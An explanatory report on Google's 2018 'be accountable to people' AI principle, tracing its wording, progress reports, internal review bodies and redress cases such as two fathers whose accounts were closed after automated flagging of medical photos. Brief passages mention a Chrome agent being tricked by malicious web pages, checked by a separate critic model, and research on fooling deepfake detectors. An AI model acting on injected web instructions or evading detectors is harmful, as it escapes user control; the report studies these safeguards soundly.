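# Google's 2018 promise that its AI would "be accountable to people"

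## What Google promised in 2018 and how it reported on it

Google issued its AI Principles, a public statement of how it would develop and use artificial intelligence, in June 2018 and rewrote them in February 2025. The 2018 version set out seven objectives and four kinds of application Google would not pursue. Under the fourth objective, "Be accountable to people", Google promised that its AI systems would offer people explanations and ways to give feedback and appeal, and that the systems would stay under human direction and control. Google published seven progress reports on its AI governance between 2019 and 2026.

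### Where the principles came from

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the principles on Twitter on 7 June 2018, in a message that appears in City A.M.'s *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*. The announcement came during a dispute over Google's contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees had protested against the contract, and Digital Trends noted that the company had reportedly agreed not to renew it.

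Part of the blog post that went with the tweet reads as an answer to the protest, though the post does not mention Maven. Google ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

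Maven explains the timing and the weapons clause. It explains the fourth objective, on accountability, less well, because Google had started drafting before the protest. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* dates the company's work on an ethical charter to 2017, after user research on algorithmic fairness that began in 2014. Google also tested early versions on outsiders. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes confidential roundtables in ten countries with advocacy groups, business groups, think tanks and governments. The accountability objective probably came more from that slower work on ordinary products than from the dispute over drones.

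The seven objectives were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the other six. They had less force than the exclusions. Google said that it "will not design or deploy" AI in the four excluded areas, but that it would "assess AI applications in view of" the objectives. The principles therefore banned weapons but only required Google to assess a product with no appeal process, and Google did not say what would follow if the product did badly.

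### Four promises in two sentences

The accountability objective is 27 words long, the shortest of the seven. Google promised to design AI systems "that provide appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and said that its AI technologies "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control". These four promises differ greatly in their value to someone who has had an automated decision go against them, such as a person whose video was taken down by an AI system or who was refused a bank loan because of a model's score.

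An opportunity for feedback lets that person tell the company that the system made a mistake. A button is enough to provide it, and nobody has to reply. Engineers may use the complaint to improve the next version of the system, but the video stays down in the meantime.

A company can explain its use of AI by telling people that it uses AI, by describing in general which factors the system uses, or by giving the reasons for a particular decision. The loan applicant needs those reasons to discover, for example, that the bank had the wrong income on file. Google promised "relevant" explanations, which could mean any of the three.

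An appeal lets a person affected by a system's decision have it reconsidered. Of the three things in the first sentence, it is the most valuable to the individual because only it can change the outcome. It also takes the most work to provide, because somebody with the authority to reverse the decision has to look at the case again, and the person affected has to know how to reach them. Google did not say that a person would hear the appeal, or that the appeal would be independent of the team that built the system.

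Human direction and control protect people whether or not they complain. Somebody decides what the system may do, monitors it, and can overrule it or switch it off. The applicant may never learn that this person exists. Here too Google left the main question open by not saying who holds that control. It could be one of Google's own engineers, an employee of the bank, or the user of a consumer product. A user's control over her own settings does not protect someone else the system is used to assess.

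The first sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. Google may have promised explanations and appeal outright, with "appropriate opportunities" applying only to feedback, or it may have promised appropriate opportunities for all three. The second reading is more natural, and it makes the promise weaker because Google could decide that a given product called for no appeal at all.

### What the wording left open

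"Appropriate" appears twice in the 27 words and limits the promise each time. The qualifier is defensible, because the same objectives had to cover spam filters, photo tools and systems that help doctors diagnose cancer, and a misfiled email doesn't warrant a formal hearing. But somebody has to judge what is proportionate in each case, and Google supplied no test for doing so.

The accountability objective is less specific than others in the same document. In the objective on unfair bias, Google named race, gender, income and other characteristics. The safety objective mentions testing in constrained environments and monitoring after deployment. For the seventh objective, Google listed four factors to weigh, including the scale of a technology's impact and whether the company was supplying a general tool or a custom system. The accountability objective includes no comparable detail, such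 as a class of decisions that people must always be able to appeal.

Google also did not say who the "people" were. They could be users of Google's products or everyone its systems affect. The difference matters most where Google sells a component and another firm makes the decision. If a bank runs its lending model on Google's cloud, for example, a rejected applicant has dealt only with the bank. It is unclear from the text whether Google owed that applicant an explanation or only had to give the bank the tools to provide one.

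Google also set no date by which its products would offer appeals, set no time limit for answering them, and did not commit to publishing how many succeeded. The company would assess its own compliance. It promised "internal and external engagement", which committed it to listening but gave no outsider the power to rule that it had broken its promise.

Google did announce an external advisory council, but said in its 2019 progress report that it later found it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role would be, or how Google would take its views into account. The company conceded that the council "would not be able to function as we had hoped". As an advisory body, the council would have had no power to enforce the accountability objective, but it might have asked in public what "appropriate" meant.

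According to Digital Trends, Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". A standard is concrete if two people who know the same facts about a product can usually agree on whether it complies. The ban on weapons comes fairly close to that, but the accountability objective does not. If a product had a feedback button but no way to appeal, a defender could call the arrangement appropriate, a critic could call it a breach, and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement.

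In a later PDF version, *AI Principles*, Google added a note that its list of excluded applications "may evolve" but did not change the accountability objective. Any definite meaning for "appropriate" would therefore have to come from Google's practice, which it described publicly in its progress reports.

### The progress reports

Google published five editions covering 2019 to 2023. Besides the 2019 and 2021 editions already mentioned, these are *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) and *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). The next report, *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), came out in February 2025, the same month the company rewrote the principles. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) followed a year later. Only the first five of these seven reports have "AI Principles" in their titles.

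| Edition | How Google arranged it | Where the accountability objective comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | By activity: training, technical work, internal processes, outreach | Only in the box listing the principles, in shortened form |
| 2020 | The same | Only in the box |
| 2021 | Governance, tools, product impact, public policy | Only in the box |
| 2022 | The same, with a run through the seven objectives under product impact | A short entry of its own, and a mention in a case study |
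| 2023 | The same | Full text, and a section of its own |
| February 2025 | Govern, map, measure, manage | Seven objectives gone; feedback and explanation among the ways to reduce risk |
| February 2026 | Layers of governance, with case studies | Seven objectives gone; feedback as a monitoring signal, human confirmation for some actions by AI agents |

Google reported on the objective by name in two of seven editions. In the first three years, readers could learn a good deal about the company's AI governance but almost nothing about whether people could appeal. In the shortened wording in the box, "We will design AI systems" became "providing appropriate opportunities". Without a subject, the phrase reads more like a description of good AI than a promise.

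The numbers in the early editions mostly measure effort. In 2019 Google reported 79 research papers, 12 new open-source tools and more than 10,000 employees with training on unfair bias in machine learning. By 2021, according to Google, its courses on the principles had reached more than 19,000 employees. Some of the papers and tools dealt with explaining what models do, but they mainly served developers and researchers. None of the three early editions gives the number of complaints received, appeals heard or decisions reversed, which would help show whether Google was accountable to the people its AI affected.

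Google did report some work relevant to accountability under other headings. The 2020 edition has a case study of a tool that recognises celebrities' faces in professional media, for which Google provided an opt-out and a grievance mechanism after an outside human rights assessment. In 2021, Google reported that its cloud division had decided against a creditworthiness product and later paused custom work in the area, citing the objective on unfair bias. Credit scoring is also a strong case for explanation and appeal, since a refusal does serious harm and often rests on data that the applicant could correct. Declining to build the system protected applicants better than an appeal process would have, but the account shows that the unfair bias objective, rather than the accountability one, gave reviewers something definite to apply.

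The 2022 edition was the first to discuss the objectives one at a time, and its two-sentence entry on accountability does mention appeal. A case study in the same report gives a better idea of how reviewers understood the objective. Researchers had built a dataset for testing gender bias in translation, and the reviewers, citing "Be accountable to people", recommended a data card, a short public document on how a dataset was made and tested. Google described such cards for datasets, and model cards for AI models, as a consistent outcome of its reviews. The cards help other researchers and anyone auditing a system, but they don't explain a wrong decision to the person it affects or give that person anyone to take it up with.

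In 2023 Google printed the objective in full and gave it a section focused on Bard, the chatbot it had launched that year. The section lists four features: thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, a button that suggests searches for checking an answer, links for reporting problems, and controls for storing or deleting one's activity. It does not mention appeal. Google called these features some of its "explainability practices". The label is odd because two of the features are feedback channels, one is a privacy setting, and the search button helps a user check whether an answer is true without showing why the system gave it.

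Google may have left out appeal deliberately. Elsewhere in the 2023 edition, it said that product teams explaining generative AI to the public should make clear when a product uses it, show people how to give feedback, and show them how they are in control. That guidance does not mention appeal either. Appeal matters less for a chatbot, which does not decide anybody's loan and can be asked again if a user dislikes its answer. But the objective covered all of Google's AI, including systems that rank, filter and remove other people's material. The only full section Google ever devoted to the objective was about a chatbot, for which appeal, the hardest of the four promises, hardly arises.

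The 2022 and 2023 editions covered the seven objectives in turn. With those objectives gone, Google organized its February 2025 report around the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Google had already been folding its AI reviews into its general risk management in 2023. The change brought some gains, as Google could now report that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace held certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that an outside evaluation had rated its cloud AI "mature". This is more external checking than the accountability objective ever received, but the assessors examined Google's management of AI, and their assessments don't give an applicant with a grievance a hearing.

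Google later gave the old promises a different purpose. In 2025 it discussed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under monitoring, as a way for its teams to notice faults and fix them quickly. It defined explainability as helping people understand how an AI application works, and its example was the disclaimer that output may be inaccurate and that users should verify it. Every user sees the same notice, so it cannot explain a particular decision to the person affected. In the 2026 edition Google again treated user feedback as one source of monitoring data, alongside usage logs and signals from social media. That edition was stronger on human control, with a rule that an AI agent in the Chrome browser must get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment or posts on social media.

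## How people were to direct and control the systems

Google promised in the second sentence of the accountability objective that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". The company put this into practice mainly by letting employees review a project and change or stop it before launch, and by giving users some settings and confirmation steps after launch.

### From a request to a decision

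Any Google employee could ask for an AI Principles review, an internal assessment of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea against the principles. The central reviewers also searched upcoming projects and customer deals for risky cases, so a team could face a review it hadn't requested. Still, in 2020 Google described the formal review as a step for sensitive fields and for projects whose ethical problems were hard to judge. By 2023, Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects, which produce text, images or other content.

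The Responsible Innovation team, which began in 2018 with about six full-time staff, ran the reviews. It drew on social scientists, ethicists, engineers, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time. They assessed each project against the full set of principles and looked for similar cases in earlier reviews.

In 2022 the team adopted an updated risk framework, in which risk was the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers considered the risk without any safeguards, then chose safeguards to match it. They also counted the harm of not launching, such as leaving doctors without a tool that could help diagnose a disease. The method is sensible for comparing products but fits the accountability objective less well. A system that wrongly refuses loans to a few people can score lower than one that mildly annoys millions, even though the people refused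 loans have a greater need to appeal.

Reviewers and the project team then worked out changes, often over several rounds. Leaders signed off on the changes, which became part of the product's development plan. Google's 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Most projects could go ahead if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, which often included publishing a model card or data card.

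By early 2020, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley had found five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. Because their paper could help people make deepfakes as well as detect them, one of the Google researchers asked for a review. The reviewers approved the paper, but Google decided not to release the model behind it.

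Reviewers could also relax a restriction. When Google began testing Parti and Imagen, two models that make images from text, it blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees trying the models complained that rival systems had no such limit. Their complaints prompted researchers to look for a looser rule. The researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces, found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, and began to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. People whose faces might appear in fake images had no comparable way to ask for a tighter rule. Google still held Imagen back from the public in 2022, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes.

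If a project raised a hard question, or one that affected several products, the central team could pass it to the Advanced Technology Review Council. This committee of senior executives made the final decision and could order major changes or stop the project.

The central team kept its decisions as case studies for later reviewers, and a run of similar cases could lead to a company-wide rule. In 2019, for example, Google allowed researchers to publish a paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from little data. It did not plan to release the code, because people might use it to imitate someone's voice. After several more text-to-speech projects reached the executives, they set a company-wide approach that included keeping such models closed. This resembles case law, except that the library of cases was internal. Google published a few cases that it chose, so an outsider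 could not look up how reviewers had treated a comparable product and ask for the same treatment.

### The three tiers

By 2021 this system had grown into what Google called a three-tiered structure. The first tier was the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety.

The second tier consisted of the Responsible Innovation team and specialised bodies. A Health Ethics Committee, created in 2020, brought in experts in bioethics and clinical medicine. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had one committee for its own AI products and another for custom work. The four senior executives on the custom work committee all had to agree on every decision.

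The Advanced Technology Review Council was the third tier. Its rotating members came from product, research and business. In 2018 the council backed a proposal from Google Cloud not to offer general-purpose facial recognition before working through the technical and policy questions. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and decided that research could continue cautiously but no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review.

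The review structure gave particular people the power to reject projects, which is more than the wording of the objective required. But "human direction and control" can also mean control over a system's individual decisions. A committee may examine a lending model thoroughly and approve it without anyone looking at a particular loan refusal. Google's accounts of its reviews are almost entirely about control over projects.

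### How many reviews, and what they stopped

Google reported "hundreds" of reviews in its 2019, 2020 and 2022 editions. It said the number more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, mostly because teams were putting generative AI models into products. In a 2022 blog post, however, the company referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. The 2023 increase implies perhaps 250 reviews in 2022, so the total could have reached the thousands only if Google had done many more in earlier years. The larger figure may include consultations or reviews by individual product areas.

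Some products went through several reviews. LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google let outsiders try in an experimental app, had been through eleven by the end of 2022. Google said it was taking care over fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in the system. This suggests that Google took the model seriously, but the number of reviews alone is weak evidence of control. It would be stronger evidence alongside a list of what the reviewers changed, or the share of all projects they turned down.

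The pause on creditworthiness AI is better evidence, because Google gave up business. The company had identified credit as an area of concern for algorithmic unfairness in 2017. In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee decided against building a system to assess creditworthiness, and it reached the same decision when it looked again in mid-2020. Meanwhile, the committee for custom work declined many proposals from customers. These decisions led to the pause, which was to last until Google Cloud could reduce the risks. Google reported in 2021 that the pause was still in force.

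Google reported in 2021 that its reviewers had also decided not to release models that create photorealistic synthetic faces, because they feared people would use the models to make deepfakes. In both cases, people inside the company directed what its AI would do, as the objective promised, and did so before anyone had a wrong decision to complain about.

### Controls in users' hands

Google gave users direct control over some features, such as Face Match, which allows the Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera, to recognise members of a household and show each their own calendar and reminders. Google's developers worried that people would find facial recognition in the home intrusive, so they left the feature off by default. Users have to read a notice about how it handles their data before turning it on, and can later opt out and delete the face data. The device encrypts the stored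 face model and, after setup, does all the matching itself, without sending video or images to Google.

Face Match is off by default, which matters because many people never change their settings. But the people who set up the device control this setting, so a guest in the same room has to rely on the host's choice.

An AI agent needs a different kind of control because it acts for the user over many steps, and a single choice at the start cannot cover them all. Google's Chrome agent, which can carry out tasks on websites, must get the user's confirmation before each sensitive action. Google counts payments, social media posts and the use of credentials such as passwords as sensitive. For instance, the agent may fill a shopping basket by itself, but the user has to approve the purchase.

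Google described another safeguard for the same agent, the "User Alignment Critic", a separate AI model that reviews the actions the agent proposes and vetoes any that do not match what the user asked for. Google calls it an "independent reviewer". It is independent of the agent, but no person takes part in the veto. If the Critic wrongly allows an action that is not one of the sensitive kinds, the user may learn of it only afterwards.

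There are good reasons to use both human confirmation and automated checks. A person who had to approve every click would soon stop reading the requests, and the agent would save no time. An automated check can examine every step, including those that a malicious web page has tricked the agent into proposing. But only human confirmation meets the 2018 promise in its plain sense, because a person makes the decision.

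### Disputes over who did the reviewing

Google's arrangements for overseeing its AI led to several public disputes, the first over outside advice. In 2019 the company cancelled its external advisory council about a week after launching it. A spokesperson said Google would "find different ways of getting outside opinions", according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*.

Google hired Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit organisation, to carry out human rights assessments. By 2021 it was also holding quarterly roundtables with experts from universities and a policy institute to discuss the possible harms of AI. These outside advisers sometimes influenced a product, but Google chose them and decided what to consult them about.

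A more damaging dispute began in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research group, lost her job after disagreeing with the company over her paper on the dangers of large language models. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) reported that Google fired the group's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Mitchell had used a script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. In April 2021 Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the group saw as an important ally, resigned. In BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, some members of the group said that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, and other leaders had racial and gender blind spots.

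Google responded in its 2021 progress report. It did not name Gebru and wrote that "a prominent researcher left", though she and much of the press said that the company had fired her. Google said that it had afterwards updated its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent. It had also appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures, more than doubled its staff retention team, and brought dozens of responsible AI teams into one organisation.

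Gebru's departure is relevant to the AI Principles reviews because reviewers can only weigh the risks they know about, and her paper concerned the technology that the executive council took up the following year. Her departure does not prove that the reviews were failing, since her group did research and did not run them. The changes to research review addressed a complaint about how Google had handled the paper, but did not settle whether a researcher could publish findings about Google's own technology that its managers disliked.

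Later disputes concerned where the reviewers belonged in the company. In 2022 Google enlarged the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. A compliance office mostly checks whether projects meet rules, but the accountability objective did not define "appropriate", so people had to use judgement to apply it. Google, however, called the move "a milestone moment" that would allow more centralised governance across its products.

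Google reportedly broke up the team in early 2024. Pichai did not name it in *Building for our AI future*, a note he sent to employees that April. He wrote that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. The responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai argued that this would create clearer responsibility and accountability at every level. He was writing about accountability between teams, and the note's stated purpose was to simplify decisions and help the company work faster.

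In August 2026 Google was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The transfer brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and policy work, and raised concerns inside Google that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

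Reviewers who work beside the people building a model see problems early, but they may share a manager with colleagues who want to launch it. Working further away can make reviewers more independent, but they know less about the model. Moving them into global affairs could leave them both less informed and less independent, since that department has its own interest in how Google looks to governments.

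### Launch forums and the AGI Futures Council

By February 2026 Google was describing different decision-makers. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Products built on those models go through centralised expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of application. Google said its rewritten principles guide these reviews. It did not list the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council among its governance forums.

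Approving models and products separately makes sense because one model may be used in dozens of products with very different risks. But some problems could be missed, because the people who approve a model cannot foresee every use, and those who approve a product may assume that someone has already dealt with the model's faults.

The AGI Futures Council sits above these forums and is made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The council considers long-term matters such as technical safety, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AGI widely. Its board members give it a higher standing than the Advanced Technology Review Council had, but it makes recommendations to the board and management, whereas the older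 council could stop a project.

### Whom the reviewers answered to

All these arrangements are open to the objection that they made Google's staff answerable to its executives and not to the people its AI affected. Being accountable to someone ordinarily means that they can demand reasons and that there are consequences if the reasons are bad. By that test, the objection is largely right. Only employees could ask for an AI Principles review. Executives decided the hardest cases, and some of them ran the businesses that stood to gain from a launch. A person harmed by a system had no right to start a review, give evidence to it, or see the result.

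Google could argue that its reviewers considered the interests of the people its AI affected. The reviewers consulted employees from underrepresented groups and sometimes commissioned human rights assessments. For example, the pause on creditworthiness AI protected loan applicants who did not know that a committee was reviewing it.

The reviews could prevent harm, but they didn't make Google accountable to the public, because Google's managers decided how long the protection lasted. If Google Cloud had lifted the pause, loan applicants could not have objected through the review system.

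The objective did not say which humans would control the systems. Internal reviews could therefore satisfy its sentence on human control while doing little to make the AI accountable "to people", as its heading promised.

The power to request a review also gave employees little control over the executives. Those who disagreed with an executive decision could protest or leave. Several have said publicly they resigned over an April 2026 deal that allows the US military to use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

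Public bodies have more leverage than either group. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called Google's global head of human rights to answer questions about the company's AI, including questions about accountability. Such a committee can press Google to explain itself in public, but it cannot reopen the company's internal reviews or overturn a decision about an individual.

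## Feedback, explanations and appeal in practice

In its 2022 progress report, Google wrote that it designed its AI systems with "clear opportunities for user feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". In 2018 it had promised "appropriate" opportunities, so the new wording was a little stronger. It was also narrower, because "user feedback" leaves out people affected by a system they do not use. To support the statement, Google cited a handbook for designers and a training course, but no product in which people could appeal.

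### Advice to product teams

Google first released its People + AI Guidebook in 2019. Google described the handbook as a public record of its emerging methods for designing AI around people, including how to keep humans involved, invite feedback, explain the system and allow appeals. The guidebook can help a team that has already decided to offer an appeal, but it doesn't require any team to offer one. Outsiders also can't tell from it which Google products follow its advice.

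Google launched the course in 2022 to teach user experience designers, product managers and machine-learning developers how to explain AI products to the people who use them. Participants rated its content 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average, but only a test on users could show whether the course helped users understand the products better.

In 2023 Google listed three points for generative AI teams under "simple, helpful explanations": disclosure, feedback and user control. Only disclosure is a form of explanation. The list did not include appeal, which Google had said in 2022 was part of its designs.

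The same report recommended giving explanations throughout a product, "not just at the moment of decision". This is good advice for a chatbot, since people who know beforehand that it makes things up can decide how much to rely on it. But when a system closes accounts or rejects applications, people most need an explanation at the moment of decision.

Google was more specific about redress in a framework it piloted in 2022 for reviewing surveillance technology. The possible safeguards included grievance mechanisms, channels for reporting misuse, and algorithms that were explainable or open to audit by independent experts. Google also wanted explanations of AI surveillance to be easy for users to find and understand. Reviewers could choose among these safeguards, so the framework guaranteed none of them, but it shows that Google could describe possible forms of redress when it considered one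 kind of harm at a time.

### What Google does with feedback

Feedback was the easiest of the objective's promises to keep, and Google has largely kept it for its users. Developers who use Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's AI Studio can fill in a form, and users of the Gemini app can add a comment to their thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Outsiders have little way of checking what Google does with these comments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large AI models that many products run on. To earn the point for feedback, a company had to tell people how to submit it and publish a summary of the feedback it received. Google did not earn the point because it published no summary, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains the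 company's answers and the scorers' comments.

This test goes beyond what Google promised in 2018, which was only to provide opportunities for feedback. A summary would still be useful, because it would let outsiders see whether Google had fixed a fault that thousands of people had complained about.

Google handles reports of security flaws more openly. It told the scorers that it receives about 200 a week, that low-priority ones may wait a couple of weeks for a response when it is busy, and that it features reports online. Since 2010 it has also run a reward programme for people who find flaws, which now covers AI products. These practices earned Google the points. For reports of misuse, such as someone using Gemini to run a disinformation campaign, Google pointed to two forms but earned no point, because it did not say how quickly it would respond or whether it would disclose the results.

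The difference is understandable, because a security flaw threatens Google itself and the researcher who finds one has a skill the company needs. But Google already knows how to run a complaints process with expected response times and published results. It could run a similar one for people who report that its AI has treated them wrongly, although it would have to sort through many more complaints and protect the privacy of the people involved.

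Google's total score fell by six points between 2024 and 2025, while the average for all companies fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators, so the fall does not necessarily mean that Google became more secretive. They had also dropped the indicators on whether companies justify action against users and let them appeal, and replaced them with indicators on how often companies enforce their policies and how the policies vary by region. The 2025 scores therefore do not measure Google's appeals.

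### Google's case against explaining everything

Google set out its doubts about explanations in October 2020, when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on four draft principles for explainable AI. Under the first, AI systems would supply evidence or reasons for all their outputs. Google (2020) supported the general aim but argued that many systems could not meet all four principles and that some did not need to. For example, a person who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it.

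One of Google's objections was technical. GPT-3, then a leading language model, had 175 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Google argued that no person could understand a faithful account of how they all interacted, and that computing one for every output would be infeasible. Developers could use a much simpler model that people can follow, but it would be less accurate at many tasks.

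Google also warned that detailed explanations could expose private data or intellectual property, and could help people get around systems that protect users. The last point is the most persuasive, because if an email service told spammers exactly which features it had used to identify their messages, they would change those features. The privacy objection applies to some explanations but not others, since a bank can tell an applicant what income it has on file for her without revealing anything about other customers. Protecting intellectual property mainly serves the company, so it is a weaker reason for refusing to explain a decision to the person it harms.

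These objections apply mostly to explaining how a model works internally. Someone whose account Google has closed usually needs simpler facts, such as which file led to the closure, which rule it broke and whether a person reviewed it. Google can provide these without explaining the model's weights.

Google accepted that some decisions call for more explanation than others. It told NIST that systems that review loan applications might need to follow the four principles more literally, while film recommendations might need no explanation. This distinction clarifies "relevant explanations" more than anything in the 2018 objective does, and Google could have written it into the AI Principles.

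Google again cited security when it declined to tell the Stanford researchers which main public datasets it used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said attackers could use the details to poison the data or extract private information. It cited business confidentiality for withholding figures on which of its products use the model most. Neither reason would prevent it from publishing a summary of user complaints.

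### Model cards and data cards

Google suggested to NIST that a company could publish a model card instead of giving reasons for each output. The card would describe a system's design, limits, risks and suitable uses. Google argued that this would sometimes help users, customers and regulators more than an explanation of a particular output. It added that outside experts could analyse an output that had caused harm.

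Google is probably right in the case of a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems. The hospital needs to know how often each system makes mistakes and for which patients, and it cannot learn that from the reasons for a single diagnosis. But a patient who has received a wrong diagnosis cannot learn anything about her own scan from a card that gives the average error rate.

Documentation was a sensible way to be accountable for the translation dataset whose reviewers recommended a data card in 2022. Google's researchers had built the dataset from Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries, to test whether translation software gets a person's gender right across several sentences. A dataset makes no decisions about anyone, so there was nothing to appeal, but other researchers needed to know its limits, including the shortage of biographies of non-binary people on Wikipedia.

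In 2023 Google tried out a "generative AI system card" for people without technical training, including journalists, auditors and ordinary users. The card described a whole product, the chatbot Bard, and not just the underlying model. It was meant for more of the "people" in Google's objective than earlier cards were, but it still gave everyone the same general description.

Google had ways to examine individual outputs. Its Learning Interpretability Tool shows how inputs affect a model's prediction and can trace an error to the training data, and by 2022 Google was using it to improve models for Search. The tool is public, but it is for people who build or study models. Users got something closer to an individual explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an option to "Show thinking" after it answers. Unlike a model card, this relates to the user's own question. By Google's reasoning in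 2020, however, an account that a person can read has to simplify what happens inside the model.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while promoting it as its most capable model. Critics said this broke public commitments, Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April. They cited Google's July 2023 pledge at the White House, made with other AI companies, to publish reports on major new models, and a commitment it made at an international summit in 2024.

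The card appeared about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". British lawmakers also scrutinised the delay, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Members of the public were already using the model and needed to know its risks, although Google had called the release a "preview". That label offers a possible defence, because a company may still be changing a preview, and a full report could be out of date by the time it launches the finished version. But Google could have published a short card at once and expanded it later.

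The three-week delay in publishing the model card matters because Google had made these cards a standard result of its AI Principles reviews and presented them as a way of being accountable. Publishing one on time was also much easier than running an appeals system. Still, the delay was short, and nobody needed the card to challenge a decision about themselves.

### An opt-out for celebrities

The clearest case of Google building redress into an AI product is Celebrity Recognition, its tool for identifying famous people in professional media. An actor could ask Google to exclude her from the tool, and people could submit complaints about it.

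These measures helped people who were not Google's customers. A media company uses the tool, but the actor whose face it recognises may never have dealt with Google. The opt-out was also stronger than an appeal in one way, because the actor did not have to show that the tool had made a mistake.

The celebrity opt-out was an easy case, however. There are few celebrities, Google knows whom the tool can recognise, and many of them have agents or lawyers to complain for them. Removing one face also does little damage to the product. An opt-out would not work for a system that looks for child abuse, because abusers would use it to avoid detection. People whom such a system wrongly flags as abusers need a good way to appeal instead.

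### Two fathers and their medical photos

In February 2021 Google's software flagged photos that two fathers had taken of their small children. Both children had genital infections, and medical professionals had asked for the pictures. Kashmir Hill reported the cases in the New York Times in August 2022, naming the fathers as Mark, from San Francisco, and Cassio, from Houston.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Google reported both fathers to the authorities without telling the men, and local police investigated them. Google employees also looked through Mark's whole collection of family photos. The police soon cleared both fathers, but Google did not restore their accounts.

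9to5Google reported that Mark also lost his phone number, which he had through Google's mobile service, so the San Francisco police could not reach him on it to say they had cleared him. Gizmodo reported that Cassio lost his email address while he and his wife were buying a house.

Mark could give feedback by telling Google that it had made a mistake, and he sent it the police document saying that there had been "no crime committed". This did not change the result.

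Google's failure to explain itself at first is defensible because a warning could give a real abuser time to destroy evidence. That reason no longer applied once the police had finished investigating. Google later gave the press more detailed reasons, which TechSpot reported. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos and had also found a video, made six months earlier, of a child lying in bed with an unclothed woman.

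Mark said he did not remember the video but could imagine filming his wife and son one morning. He could no longer view it because Google had closed his account, which took away the material he needed to answer its accusation. In a fair process, Google would have told him about the video and let him respond before making its final decision.

Mark's appeal failed too. EFF wrote that Google "refused to hear" it, even after he sent in the police finding. Google told the New York Times that it stood by its decisions. It could argue that the police decide whether someone has committed a crime, while Google decides whether someone has broken its rules, and that giving an account back to an abuser would be very dangerous. EFF accepted that Google may choose its users. But the police had investigated Mark and cleared him, which was strong new evidence about what Google suspected him of, and an appeal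 that cannot consider such evidence seems to serve little purpose.

Google came closest to keeping its fourth promise, human direction and control, because employees checked the photos before the company reported the fathers. EDRi's *Does Google accuse you of child abuse?* makes this point to counter the view that human review will correct a computer's errors. Paediatricians train Google's reviewers to look for problems such as rashes, but the reviewers do not consult medical experts about individual cases. Human review could protect Mark only if the reviewer recognised that his photo was taken for a diagnosis, as a doctor might have.

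Mark considered suing but decided it was not worth the estimated cost of about $7,000. Neither father got his account back, according to an update from Hill in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once the New York Times raised her case with Google.

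It is unclear how many others Google has wrongly accused. In 2021 it filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If Google were wrong about one in a thousand of those accounts, it would have wrongly accused about 270 people that year. EFF thought the true number could be in the hundreds or thousands.

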